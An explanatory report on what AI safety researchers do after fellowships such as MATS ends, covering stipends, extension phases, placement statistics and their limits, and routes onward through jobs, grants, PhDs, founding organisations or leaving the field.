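# What AI safety researchers do after a fellowship such as MATS ends

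## What stops when a fellowship ends?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through faults or misuse. Newcomers often enter the field through a fellowship, a fixed-term program that gives each fellow a mentor, a research project and usually a stipend. The largest is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a non-profit program in Berkeley and London. MATS (2026) says it began working with researchers in late 2021, and it counted 631 alumni by August 2026.

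A MATS fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks. When it ends, the fellow loses the stipend, the mentor's time and the desk, and has to find replacements. The handoff is the move from a program to the next paid position or course of study. How hard it is depends a good deal on how much the program provided.

For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and an office. It also pays for compute (rented computing power for experiments), up to $16,000 a month in technical subjects and $8,000 in others. For the previous cohort, the stipend was $5,000 and the compute budget was $8,000. The mentor is usually a working researcher with a job elsewhere, perhaps at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) or at a smaller organisation that works mainly on safety. Fellows can expect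 at least an hour a week with their mentor, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning, stalled projects and career decisions.

*MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (Kane, 2026) describes the support Kane received as a fellow in the January to March 2026 cohort. Staff found him a place to live, had lunch and dinner delivered, and handled requests for anything from snacks to a different monitor. He thinks he would have got less done with the cheaper arrangements he would have chosen for himself.

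AI Safety Camp, an online program that brings newcomers into the field, offers much less than MATS. Its 2026 edition ran from January to April, about as long as MATS, but took fewer hours each week, asking project leaders for at least ten. It had no money for stipends when it invited proposals. For the following edition, its 12th, it sought donations to cover up to $1,000 per project in tools and compute. In early 2026, MATS allowed each fellow that much for compute every week. Someone who joins the camp for ten hours a week can keep a job or continue a degree, and so has little to replace when the camp ends.

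### The last day

Fellows lose their stipend when the program ends, and MATS fellows also lose free housing and weekday meals.

Compute is hard to replace after a fellowship ends. Kane had assumed he could pay for his own experiments from his salary if MATS turned him down, but after three months he thought this was largely impossible for serious work. He and a teammate needed $3,000 on top of the standard budget. A few fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, each spent more than $40,000 over the program.

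The weekly hour with the mentor also ends, unless the mentor chooses to continue, as some do. MATS says that fellows in the group supervised by Anthropic's researchers frequently receive funding and further mentorship to finish their projects. When fellows lose the office, they also lose a source of unpublished knowledge. Kane learned over dinner with other fellows that people elsewhere were already working on two of his ideas, and he thinks he would otherwise have pursued both.

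Some fellows also lose the right to stay in the country. Roughly half of MATS fellows are international. MATS provides J-1 visas, a US category for exchange visitors, to those who need one for Berkeley, but gives no visa support for London. A J-1 visitor can stay for 30 days after the program's end date, according to Georgetown University's *J-1 Scholars FAQ*. A fellow whose visa papers ended with the Autumn 2026 program, on 4 December, would have had until 3 January 2027 to leave or arrange another way to stay.

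A new federal rule would have made it harder for visitors to extend their stay. They would have had to apply to the immigration service, pay at least $420 and be fingerprinted, or else leave and re-enter the country. A judge blocked the rule in September 2026, just before it was due to start, according to Times Higher Education's *Trump’s four-year visa cap blocked in courts* (2026). Higher courts could still overturn that ruling.

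Fellows keep some of what the program gave them. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 about how the program had helped them, respondents mentioned greater research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The 123 respondents chose to take part, so the sample probably leans towards people for whom things went well, and none of them can know how they would have fared without MATS. Alumni can also stay in the program's Slack workspace, where staff post job openings and where, according to Kane, well-known researchers answer questions from people they have never met.

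Research is often unfinished when a fellowship ends. Kane's team spent about five of its twelve weeks looking for a project worth doing. He thinks most teams took two weeks or less, but that still left only about ten for experiments and writing. Almost all the fellows who continued with MATS in spring 2024 said they did so because they had built up momentum but were still far from anything they could publish. A paper does little for a job application until it is published, and finishing it takes the compute and supervision that the fellowship provided.

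"Post-fellowship cliff" is a label for many things ending at once. It is not an established term in the field, and it fits some people badly, such as a MATS fellow who already has a job offer or someone who did AI Safety Camp in the evenings. In a job advertisement, *Extension Program Manager* (2026), MATS instead describes its extension phase as "a structured bridge into full-time safety work".

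### How the extension phase works

The extension phase is a further funded period, now 6 to 12 months, for fellows whom MATS approves to continue their research. Approval depends mostly on what they did in the main program. Every fellow completes two milestones, which in the past have been a research plan submitted about midway and a poster presented at a closing symposium.

A fellow who wants to continue must then apply with the mentor's endorsement. Reviewers assess the milestones double-blind, so neither reviewer nor fellow knows who the other is. The mentor has watched the fellow work for weeks but may be fond of the fellow or the project. Blind reviewers are less likely to have that bias, but they see only the plan and the poster. About 80% of applicants are accepted.

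According to MATS's timetable, the extension starts about two weeks after the main program ends. It resembles the main program, but with more money and time and less of nearly everything else. The stipend rises to $7,680 a month, and MATS keeps paying for housing and compute. Fellows can work from Berkeley, London or Washington, or remotely if their mentor agrees. Kane estimates that around 60% of his cohort went to London, and he attributes the split between the two main offices largely to visas.

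During the extension, MATS still supplies an office and a research manager, but it holds fellows accountable for their own progress. In the 2024 extension, there were fewer events and deadlines than before, and mentors were in touch less often. Fellows found their research managers more useful than they had in the main program. Most liked the freedom, though some felt isolated, and past fellows advised later ones to find collaborators early and plan for an absent mentor. These working conditions are closer to those of a researcher on a grant, so the extension is partly practice for working without MATS.

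Fellows can also seek a further extension, and MATS convenes reviewers again when they do. MATS now has a separate Residency of 6 to 24 months for people at a later stage, which it opened to applicants in August 2026 (*Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*).

### Who pays for it

Two years earlier the extension was shorter, and fellows had to get their own funding. MATS's *Program Overview* for the 2024 cohorts describes an extension of about four months for fellows who had already received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that made many small grants to individuals, or from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation.

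| | April to July 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 4 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Fellows | 36 | 70 to 80 in recent rounds |
| Applicants accepted | 36 of 50 (72%) | about 80% |
| Basis for the decision | mentor's endorsement, research plan, outside funding | mentor's endorsement, double-blind review of milestones |
| Money | a grant that the fellow had to win | from MATS: $7,680 a month, plus $8,000 a month for compute in the Autumn 2026 terms |

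The acceptance rates are close, but in 2024 a fellow with a good plan and a keen mentor still needed a grantmaker's approval for the extension within weeks of the main program's end. MATS has since taken over the fundraising.

The money may come from much the same source as before. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, describes it as well funded by Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). Fellows now submit one fewer application and know how much they will receive each month. The risk is also different, because every extension now depends on MATS's own budget.

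The LTFF, which paid for many of the 2024 extensions, has closed. Its managers announced the closure in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals at any time, but it has no track record yet.

MATS has used the 80% figure for two different groups. In advertising the Autumn 2026 program, it wrote that over 80% of fellows receive an extension. In its next announcement, it wrote that more than 80% of "candidates who apply" secure one, which agrees with its other pages. The share of all fellows who continue is lower, about 75% by MATS's January 2026 estimate. That estimate is consistent with recent extension rounds of 70 to 80 people, when MATS was taking about 100 fellows per cohort.

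### One cohort, several endings

MATS planned its Summer 2026 program, which ran from June through August, for 120 fellows. If 75% of them continue, 90 enter the extension and 30 finish at week 12. Those in the extension finish around March 2027 if it lasts six months, or around September 2027 if it lasts twelve.

If the 90 successful applicants were 80% of those who applied, then about 112 fellows applied, and the 30 without extensions include about 22 whom MATS turned down and 8 who did not apply. This split is rough because both percentages are rounded and come from different cohorts. Some of the 30 will have had better options. Kane guesses that 10 to 15% of his own cohort received job offers during the program or shortly after it. That would be 12 to 18 people in a cohort of 120, although a fellow can have both a job offer and an extension.

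Fellows now spend most of their time at MATS in the extension, so calling it "a three-month program" is misleading. The main phase takes 120 fellows for 12 weeks, or 1,440 fellow-weeks. Ninety extensions of 26 weeks each add 2,340. The extension then accounts for 62% of the total, close to the program's own estimate of 60%, and the share rises with every fellow who stays for a year. A typical fellow spends about nine months in the program.

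The 10-week Autumn 2026 program ended on 4 December 2026, and fellows who did not continue left then. If the usual two-week gap holds, the others will start their extensions around 18 December and finish in June or December 2027. MATS now runs three programs a year, so the Winter 2027 program will also have ended by June.

All of these people still have a handoff to make. An extension postpones it and funds fellows in the meantime, so they can finish their paper and look for a job. Kane suspects that MATS designed the extension to stop fellows from taking the first well-paid job in capabilities work (work whose main aim is to make AI systems more powerful) because they needed money for rent. He adds that MATS is happy for people to leave an extension early for full-time employment. An extension does not guarantee a job. About five months after the spring 2024 extension ended, 3 of the 18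 former fellows who answered a follow-up survey were not employed.

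## Where do former fellows end up?

By the program's own count, most MATS alumni stay in AI safety. In its call for applications to the Autumn 2026 program, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. In August 2026, MATS reported that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 were working in the field, and the share of founders was still 10%.

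MATS did not explain in either call how it counted. It is unclear whether PhD students, fellows still on an extension, or people living on savings while finishing a paper count as working in the field, or how MATS treated alumni it could not trace. In 2024 MATS said that staff were looking up where each alumnus worked, because survey data were incomplete and the information was usually public. The percentages may come from a search like that.

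MATS had already published the 80% figure, for the same pre-2025 group, in a call that closed in October 2025. Staff may have recounted in 2026 and got the same result, or they may have reused the old figure. In between, MATS advertised its Summer 2026 program using the phrase "about 80% of alumni" without a cut-off date. That would include recent graduates who had hardly had time to find a job.

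Adding the 2025 graduates could alone explain the fall to 75%. If they make up 40% of the larger group and 80% of the older alumni still work in the field, then 67.5% of the 2025 graduates do. That rate would be lower than the older alumni's, but the 2025 graduates have had less time to find such work.

### The people who did not answer

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they don't pursue those goals). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities.

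The first two groups make up 78% of respondents, or about 56 people. But if the 72 respondents are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not reply. The true share working in safety could therefore be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 did, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the share among the 85 was probably below 78%. If half of the 85 worked in safety, the overall figure would be about 63%.

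The capabilities figure is uncertain for different reasons. MATS first published it as 7%, then corrected it because the count had included people from later cohorts. The corrected figure leaves out two more capabilities workers who answered late, in September 2024. Including them would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because several other alumni also answered late. Respondents also chose their own categories. Those on safety teams at frontier labs generally ticked alignment, and some also ticked capabilities.

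For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows, a method that does not depend on anyone replying. The fellows came from nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly into a job. He estimated that around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay treats this as a rough indication. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement, rather than a formal definition, to decide who worked in safety. Several readers were surprised that the estimate was so high.

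The LinkedIn data has a problem similar to non-response, since Clay could find only people who list the fellowship on their profile. Those who moved to an unrelated field may well leave it off. His 218 MATS profiles are about half of the 446 fellows MATS reported in its call for Summer 2026. They are also a third of his whole dataset, so his figure, which matches MATS's own 80%, is partly based on the same people.

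A newer survey, from 2025, has responses from 123 MATS alumni. Its online breakdown is no help here because the number of respondents working at safety organisations differs between MATS's table and the commentary beneath it.

### Jobs, grants and degrees

Former fellows who work in AI safety are in very different circumstances. In the 2024 alumni survey, about 21 of the 56 respondents in the field were independent researchers, who have no employer and usually live on short grants. Of all respondents, 39% said job recommendations would help and 46% wanted more connections to collaborators. Just over half had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. One respondent had spent years applying for any safety position compatible with their constraints, and had found short-term grants too stressful to continue.

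MATS looked more closely at its spring 2024 extension, surveying and interviewing 18 of the 36 fellows about five months after the extension ended. It published the results as percentages, and the head counts below are calculated from those percentages and the 18 respondents.

| Situation in December 2024 | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Job at an organisation | 6% or about 17% | 1 or 3 |
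| Co-founded a safety organisation | one person | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside safety | 6% | 1 |
| Unemployed | 17% | 3 |

MATS gives two figures for jobs at organisations, 6% for "technical safety orgs" and 17% for established organisations, so the larger figure may include other kinds of employer. One respondent, for example, had taken a non-safety technical job at a frontier lab. The larger figure is more likely to be complete, because the table adds up to 18 people if that row has three and falls two short if it has one.

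More than half of these people were doing independent research or a PhD, and at most three had been hired by an established organisation. But when 16 fellows described their plans near the end of the extension, almost all hoped to join an existing organisation, as either their first or second choice. Most worried about whether they were technically ready, and some mentioned top labs that ask for three to five years of engineering experience.

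MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier lab and then did so. Several had tried, and at least one of them was unemployed at the follow-up. Plans for academia worked out better, with two people starting or continuing the PhD that had been their first choice. One person got the job they had planned for at a safety organisation, and thought they probably wouldn't have got it without MATS.

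About three-quarters of the extension cohort published their work as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS reports that in the main program before the extension, mentors rated the average fellow 8.1 out of 10 on whether they should receive support to continue their research. A mentor who gives a high score is recommending more funding for a project, which is a much smaller commitment than hiring the person.

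MATS called the three unemployed alumni "a partial failure of our offboarding processes". It listed what commonly goes wrong:

- Fellows have few backup plans when their first choice falls through.
- They struggle to move from a supervised research program into an industry role.
- Some do not have enough technical skill or research experience.

Research managers had been nudging fellows to plan their careers, but MATS had no developed process for this. MATS proposed to identify fellows at risk early, such as those with visa constraints or skill gaps, coach them throughout the extension, and help them prepare for job applications. It also acknowledged that there were more interested researchers than safety positions, which coaching would not change.

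This diagnosis is plausible, but it is based on only three cases and partly on staff impressions. The unemployment rate is just as uncertain. Half the cohort did not take part in the follow-up, so anywhere from 3 to 21 of the 36 could have been out of work. MATS also points out that five months is early, since careers often take longer to settle.

The finding about frontier labs is now out of date. In early 2025, Anthropic began its own Fellows Program, which gives people four months of funding and mentorship from its researchers. In a posting with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic reported that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part, and it reported that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work full-time on safety. The two percentages measure different things, because people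 can turn down an offer. If all 200 had finished by then, 35% would be 70 people joining one lab in under two years.

Clay estimated that around 30 former fellows, or 4.5% of his dataset, work at frontier labs but are not explicitly on a safety team. He was answering a reader who had asked how many fellows went into capabilities work. The estimate does not answer that question, because the 30 may include people in policy, security or operations, and Clay had not broken them down by role or company.

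### A second fellowship

Clay found that 72 of the 647 fellows he tracked (11.1%) went on to another fellowship. A further 67 had done one before the tracked fellowship but not after. The share who went on to another varied considerably between programs, with 6.9% for MATS (15 of 218) and 20.2% for ERA (17 of 84), a Cambridge fellowship in technical research and governance.

Clay thought this looked inefficient because the programs he had picked were all late-stage and none was meant to be much more senior than the others, so a second fellowship should not add much. A reader replied that a fellowship amounts to funding and mentorship for a career change. On that view, some people need about three months, or one fellowship, others need about six months, or two fellowships, and some will change career later or not at all.

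The reply seems right about the individual, and it helps explain the low figure for MATS. A MATS fellow who needs nine months can usually get them through an extension, which Clay's method counts as part of a single fellowship. Someone at a program with less follow-on funding has to apply elsewhere to get the same amount of time, and is then counted as a repeat fellow. A second fellowship can also be a step towards a particular employer. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places where alumni of Pivotal, a nine-week program in London, have gone.

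Clay's worry makes more sense from a funder's point of view. Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants, and someone doing a second fellowship takes a place that could have gone to a newcomer. Whether that is a waste depends on whether the second fellowship leads to jobs people would not have reached after one, which Clay's figures don't measure. His figures probably also understate how common repeat fellowships are, because his dataset includes people still in their first program and fellows tend to leave less competitive programs off LinkedIn.

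### Comparing the programs

LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London where teams of three or four write a paper, reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* puts the share at over 80% for the first cohort of Astra, which pairs fellows with senior mentors. Arb Research, a consultancy that AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned to assess the camp, estimated that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. This figure is much lower partly because it excludes people who would have joined anyway.

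| Program | Figure | Whom it covers | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% | previous cohorts | has gone on to work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | over 80% | first cohort | now works full-time in AI safety |
| MATS | 75% | graduated before 2026 | now works in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | over 35% | past cohorts | joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety |
| AI Safety Camp | 5 to 10% | participants | plausibly becomes an AI safety researcher and would not otherwise have joined the field |

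The figures in this table can't be used to rank the programs because, as the last column shows, they measure different things. The AI Safety Camp estimate excludes people who would have entered the field without the camp, while the other programs count them. Someone who worked in safety for a year and then left could count for LASR Labs, which reports what alumni have gone on to do, but not for MATS, which reports what they do now. LASR Labs also mentions alumni who do safety research within a PhD, while Astra's figure is for full-time roles. Anthropic's 35% covers a single employer. The company says it has helped many more fellows into safety work elsewhere, so the total share in the field must be higher, but it doesn't give that number.

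The programs also admit different kinds of people. Many participants at AI Safety Camp are still finding out whether they like the work. Anthropic looks for people who would be interested in a full-time job there, and its posting for the 2026 cohorts required applicants to already have the right to work in the US, Britain or Canada. That requirement screened out the visa problems that are the main obstacle to a job for some of MATS's international fellows.

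The figures are also hard to compare because Astra's follows one early cohort, whose members have had longer to find work than the average MATS graduate in the table. That could raise Astra's figure, but they have also had longer to leave the field, which could lower it. A fair comparison would require checking every fellow at the same interval after finishing, using one definition, and reporting how many could not be found.

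Other programs publish names or satisfaction scores. Häberli and colleagues list employers and universities for Pivotal's 129 alumni but give no placement rate. They also report fellows' ratings of the program, but warn that such scores are easy to game. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of more than 200 alumni, chosen because they work on AI risk, so readers can't tell from the list how common such work is. The list is also slightly out of date, since it places one alumna at the Centre for the Governance of AI while her profile on the same page lists her at Microsoft.

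ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, and one of its four criteria for success is faster career moves. The 29 participants in January and February 2026 rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, and the 26 in May and June rated theirs at 8.8. Enjoyment is easy to measure in the final week, but career outcomes take longer to appear, and many people who finish a course like this go on to a fellowship first. Clay found seven direct links between ARENA and MATS, so both programs could count the same person as a success.

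### What would have happened anyway

Funders most want to know a program's counterfactual effect, the difference between what fellows did and what they would have done without it. Even a perfect placement rate wouldn't measure this, because selective programs choose people who already have strong records and want to work in safety, and many of them would have entered the field anyway.

Of the estimates in the table, only Arb Research's for AI Safety Camp allows for this. For MATS, the only direct evidence comes from asking alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, but the figure doesn't show how many chose the weaker answer, "possibly". On timing, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Among those who had some success with job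 applications, 8% thought MATS had not contributed.

Some individual answers are more persuasive than the percentages. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. A founder is well placed to know how the founding team met, while an ordinary fellow would find it much harder to know whether an employer would have hired them a year later without the fellowship. Not every reported effect was good. One person said MATS had probably tipped them into technical research and was unsure whether that was for the better, and another came away feeling they had no place in the field.

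A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If, hypothetically, 75% of fellows and 50% of those applicants worked in safety two years later, the program could have raised the share by at most about 25 percentage points. A real comparison would be harder to interpret because some of the rejected applicants would later become fellows. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. Others would go to LASR Labs or Pivotal. The comparison would then measure MATS against the next-best fellowship, which is useful to an applicant choosing between them but gives a funder little evidence about whether fellowships work at all.

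Safety organisations hire few juniors, largely because they have too few senior people to supervise them, according to MATS's interviews with hiring managers and others. When a former fellow fills an organisation's only opening, another candidate misses out, so the field gains only the difference between the two, even if the job greatly changes the fellow's career. This is less of a problem when a new organisation creates its own positions, so the 10% of MATS alumni who co-found start-ups may matter disproportionately, provided that the start-ups would not have existed otherwise.

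Clay lists the counterfactual question as the most valuable one his dataset might help answer. He says several people who run fellowships have told him they want an answer, but that he does not yet know how to get one.

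## What are the routes onward, and how does each work?

A fellow whose funding is about to end can look for a job, apply for a grant, start a PhD, help found or run an organisation, or leave AI safety. Many try several at once. Timing is much of the difficulty, because one funder answers small requests in about five days, while a PhD application sent in December is for a place the following autumn.

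### Jobs at labs and safety organisations

Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which runs experiments on how to understand and steer powerful models, is an obvious target for a technical fellow. It wants people with significant experience in software, machine-learning or research engineering, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety work. According to the job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, published papers help but are optional, and the minimum education is a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. A fellowship can supply the research experience and the familiarity with safety work, but three months is too short for a beginner to gain the engineering experience. The listed salary was $315,000 to $340,000. The posting is undated and refers to Claude 4, a model from 2025, so the pay and the requirements may have changed.

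Candidates for technical jobs at Anthropic write code during video interviews, and one team there holds all of its interviews in Python. Candidates may look things up, but the company advises them to know the basic syntax and standard libraries to save time. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no machine-learning experience before joining. The company tells engineers to apply as engineers even if they want to do research, because they will do better in the interviews and have just as much say in the company's direction.

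Anthropic gives rejected applicants no feedback, and they can reapply only after 12 months unless their skills or experience have changed materially. A fellow whose paper is nearly finished may therefore do better to finish it, and practise by applying to other employers, before applying to Anthropic. Anthropic offers no internships, so its Fellows Program is the closest thing it has to a trial period. The company reviews program applications on a rolling basis and chooses participants through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion.

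Some safety organisations also use work tests, which give candidates with few publications another way to show their ability. MATS, for example, planned to hold interviews or paid work tests for its Residency in early December 2026. Applications closed on 31 October, with first decisions planned for late November and final offers for later in December, about eight weeks after the deadline.

### Whether to job-hunt during the program

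Kane advises most fellows not to look for a job during the main MATS program but to wait for the extension, when MATS encourages it. Applications and technical interviews take a lot of preparation, and he thinks fellows gain more by spending that time on their project, because good work earns a strong reference from the mentor. A reference mattered a great deal to him because he had no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a top conference. He makes an exception for established researchers whose CV would gain little from the mentor's name, though he wonders why they would do MATS.

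One reader, who was coming to MATS from outside the Bay Area, had expected to make the most of the AI safety community there. The reader asked why time away from the project did so much harm if fellows could look for work during an extension. Kane had enjoyed the outside events he attended, but none led to anything significant for him.

Kane's advice suits a fellow who gets an extension. About a quarter of fellows do not, and any of them who followed it would reach the last day with no applications under way. Kane also wrote it before he had found a job himself. A fellow can reduce the risk by spending a day or two updating a CV and drafting one grant application before the extension decision arrives.

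### Grants for independent research

A grant for independent research pays the fellow's living costs and sometimes compute, but the fellow has to find supervision and colleagues. Applicants usually need a short plan, a budget and some earlier work to show. In 2024 the two obvious places to apply were the LTFF and Coefficient Giving, but both have changed since then.

The LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million from 2017 onwards, according to EA Funds, which housed it. The average grant was about $43,000. The fund has since closed, so new applicants have to apply elsewhere. Its managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects and about $0.9 million to start its successor, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

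The successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typically gives grants of $10,000 to $150,000. It has a full-time team, which the LTFF lacked, but it began with only about $1 million, enough for 16 grants of $60,000. EA Funds has not promised a decision time and has warned that the first few months would be slow. It plans to publish figures in its first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

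Much of the LTFF's remaining money is going through a new platform that Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, started in summer 2026. Individuals can apply. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka explains that evaluators rank projects, donors choose which evaluators to follow, and donors who favour the same project share the cost. He expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round.

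The platform is slow for someone who needs to pay rent. The first deadline was 22 August, results were due by 22 October, and donors then have two months to pay. An applicant could wait four months for the money, or seven if they just miss a deadline. Donors can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants between rounds, but a fellow has to find and persuade one of those people.

Coefficient Giving has had no open call for technical safety research since its last one closed in April 2025, and the deadline for its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was 25 January 2026. Its program for building up the field is open to individuals but is not intended mainly for direct research. The best remaining fit for a former fellow is its *Career development and transition funding*, which covers independent study, unpaid internships, career exploration and degrees. The proposal can be no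 longer than 250 words. A fellow who wants another six months on the same project would have to explain how it leads to a career.

BlueDot Impact's Career Transition Grants are for people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million across 84 of these grants, an average of about $63,000, which would replace the MATS extension stipend for about eight months. Its Rapid Grants can also cover living costs, but they are much smaller, averaging about $3,200 ($4.3 million across 1,362 grants).

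| Program | Size | Time to a decision | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | about 5 days | a worthwhile plan and evidence of progress |
| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | about 2 weeks | full-time, with weekly updates; unspent money goes back if the person gets a full-time job |
| Coefficient Giving, career development | no stated range | usually within 6 weeks | the applicant lacks equivalent support; other income may reduce the grant |
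| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | usually $10,000 to $150,000 | no promise yet | early-stage work on advanced AI |
| *Lightcone Commons* | depends on the donors | 2 to 5 months, then up to 2 more for payment | at least one donor wants to fund it |

These funders don't give acceptance rates on their application pages, so fellows can't estimate their chances from the number of grants. Nationality and location can matter too. BlueDot cannot send money to India, China, Russia or 20 other countries, while Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from anywhere.

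A short grant can work well when it gives someone time to find an employer. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology start-up, received three to six months of support from Coefficient Giving to move into technical AI safety. He planned to work through introductory projects, but SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship and later a full-time job. He thinks he would have made the move several months later without the grant. Coefficient Giving chose to publish his story, so readers can't infer from it how often grants lead to jobs.

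Other people find independent research hard. In MATS's 2024 survey, one alum called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they had met through MATS made a world of difference. Colleagues can't solve the problem of the respondent who found short grants too stressful, since each grant soon has to be followed by another application. A shared office helps more with the loneliness, and another respondent had joined one in London through MATS.

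### A PhD

A PhD usually offers three or four years of funding in Britain and five or six in the United States, along with a supervisor and some access to university computers. Applicants need referees who know their research, and a fellowship mentor can be one. Many American computer science departments close applications in mid-December and make offers by spring for an autumn start. A fellow who finishes MATS in early December without having asked anyone for a reference has probably missed that round and would have to wait almost two years to start.

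The university or a scholarship usually pays the student a stipend well below that of the MATS extension. In return, the student may have to teach or work on the supervisor's topics. Access to compute varies widely between research groups, so fellows who train large models should ask about it before accepting a place.

Funders disagree about whether a PhD is a good use of time. BlueDot Impact generally won't pay for a master's or PhD because it thinks most people have more direct routes into useful safety work, although it allows exceptions. A major objection is how long a PhD takes. Someone who starts in autumn 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2033, and AI may have changed the field beyond recognition by then. One MATS research manager doubts that planning a career several years ahead makes sense at all. EA Funds describes a PhD as one of the safer options people may have to choose when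 they can't get funding in time.

Coefficient Giving pays for graduate study. One example it gives of a suitable applicant is an undergraduate who wants to do a master's or PhD in machine learning to work on risks from AI. It will also consider students whose existing funding restricts their research or requires them to teach. Cecil Abungu, who studies law and AI at Cambridge on one of its grants, said that without the grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his PhD.

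The finishing date of a PhD matters less than the case against doing one suggests, because students do research from early on and can leave if something better comes up. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. Another had returned to Imperial College London and was trying to build a PhD around an idea from the fellowship. The large share of people at Anthropic with PhDs is weaker evidence for doing one, because the company might have hired many of them without the degree.

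A fellow with an offer of a good safety job has little reason to start a PhD instead. A PhD looks much better for someone whose realistic alternative is a string of short grants, provided the supervisor supports safety research. Without that support, even a short absence can cause trouble. One alumnus told MATS that leaving to do unrelated work during the fellowship had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor.

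### Founding an organisation

Founders need an idea, evidence that they can carry it out, and usually one or two co-founders. They also have to spend much of their time raising money and hiring, which a research fellowship does little to teach. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in its Autumn 2026 program.

Funders say they want more people to start AI safety projects. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving complains that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see, such as policy advice in neglected countries. Funding may still be hard to get, because a funder can receive many applications and find few promising. Coefficient Giving gives no figure for how many founders it turns down.

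The first grant for a new project can be small. EA Funds says that $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project goes ahead. BlueDot Impact offers Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organisation, and decides in about four weeks. Its 19 Seed Grants averaged about $79,000, which would pay two founders for only a few months. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few large successes to make up for the rest.

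The MATS Residency accepts up to 30 experienced researchers a year, in three tracks. Incubation is for people starting a new organisation or research agenda, and MATS asks them for a 90-day plan that sets out when they would stop or change direction. Anchor is a staff research post of one to two years for people who want to pursue long projects independently. Bridge is for experts moving into AI safety from other fields, but MATS also mentions its own alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab".

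That makes the Residency a possible next step for a strong fellow who narrowly misses a lab job. It is a poor fit for someone whose only research experience is the fellowship, since even Bridge assumes a track record. MATS advises people whose main obstacle is funding or compute to consider a grant instead. Residents face a review every 12 weeks, so a two-year place may end early.

### Supporting other people's research

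Some fellows find that they like discussing research more than doing it, and research management suits them better. A research manager at MATS thinks it is essential to enjoy helping people and that a newcomer can learn the rest. People can try similar work part-time by mentoring for a research program or teaching on a short course. The same manager, who received an offer about three months after an unsuccessful application, also recommends simply applying.

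Grantmaking is another option for people who know the field well. Coefficient Giving estimates in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, is less convinced that the field mainly lacks people to assess applications. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he argues that full-time grantmakers spend too little time on technical work or building organisations to develop deep views of their own. His argument is a reason for a new fellow to get some direct experience first. Both kinds of support work also take people away from research, and a later employer may ask what they have published since.

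### Leaving AI safety

Some people leave to build skills and intend to come back. An ordinary engineering job pays well and provides experience that many fellows lack. One alumnus told MATS that they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Career advisers sometimes recommend a few years of engineering for the same reason, and because it gives people another career option if research doesn't work out.

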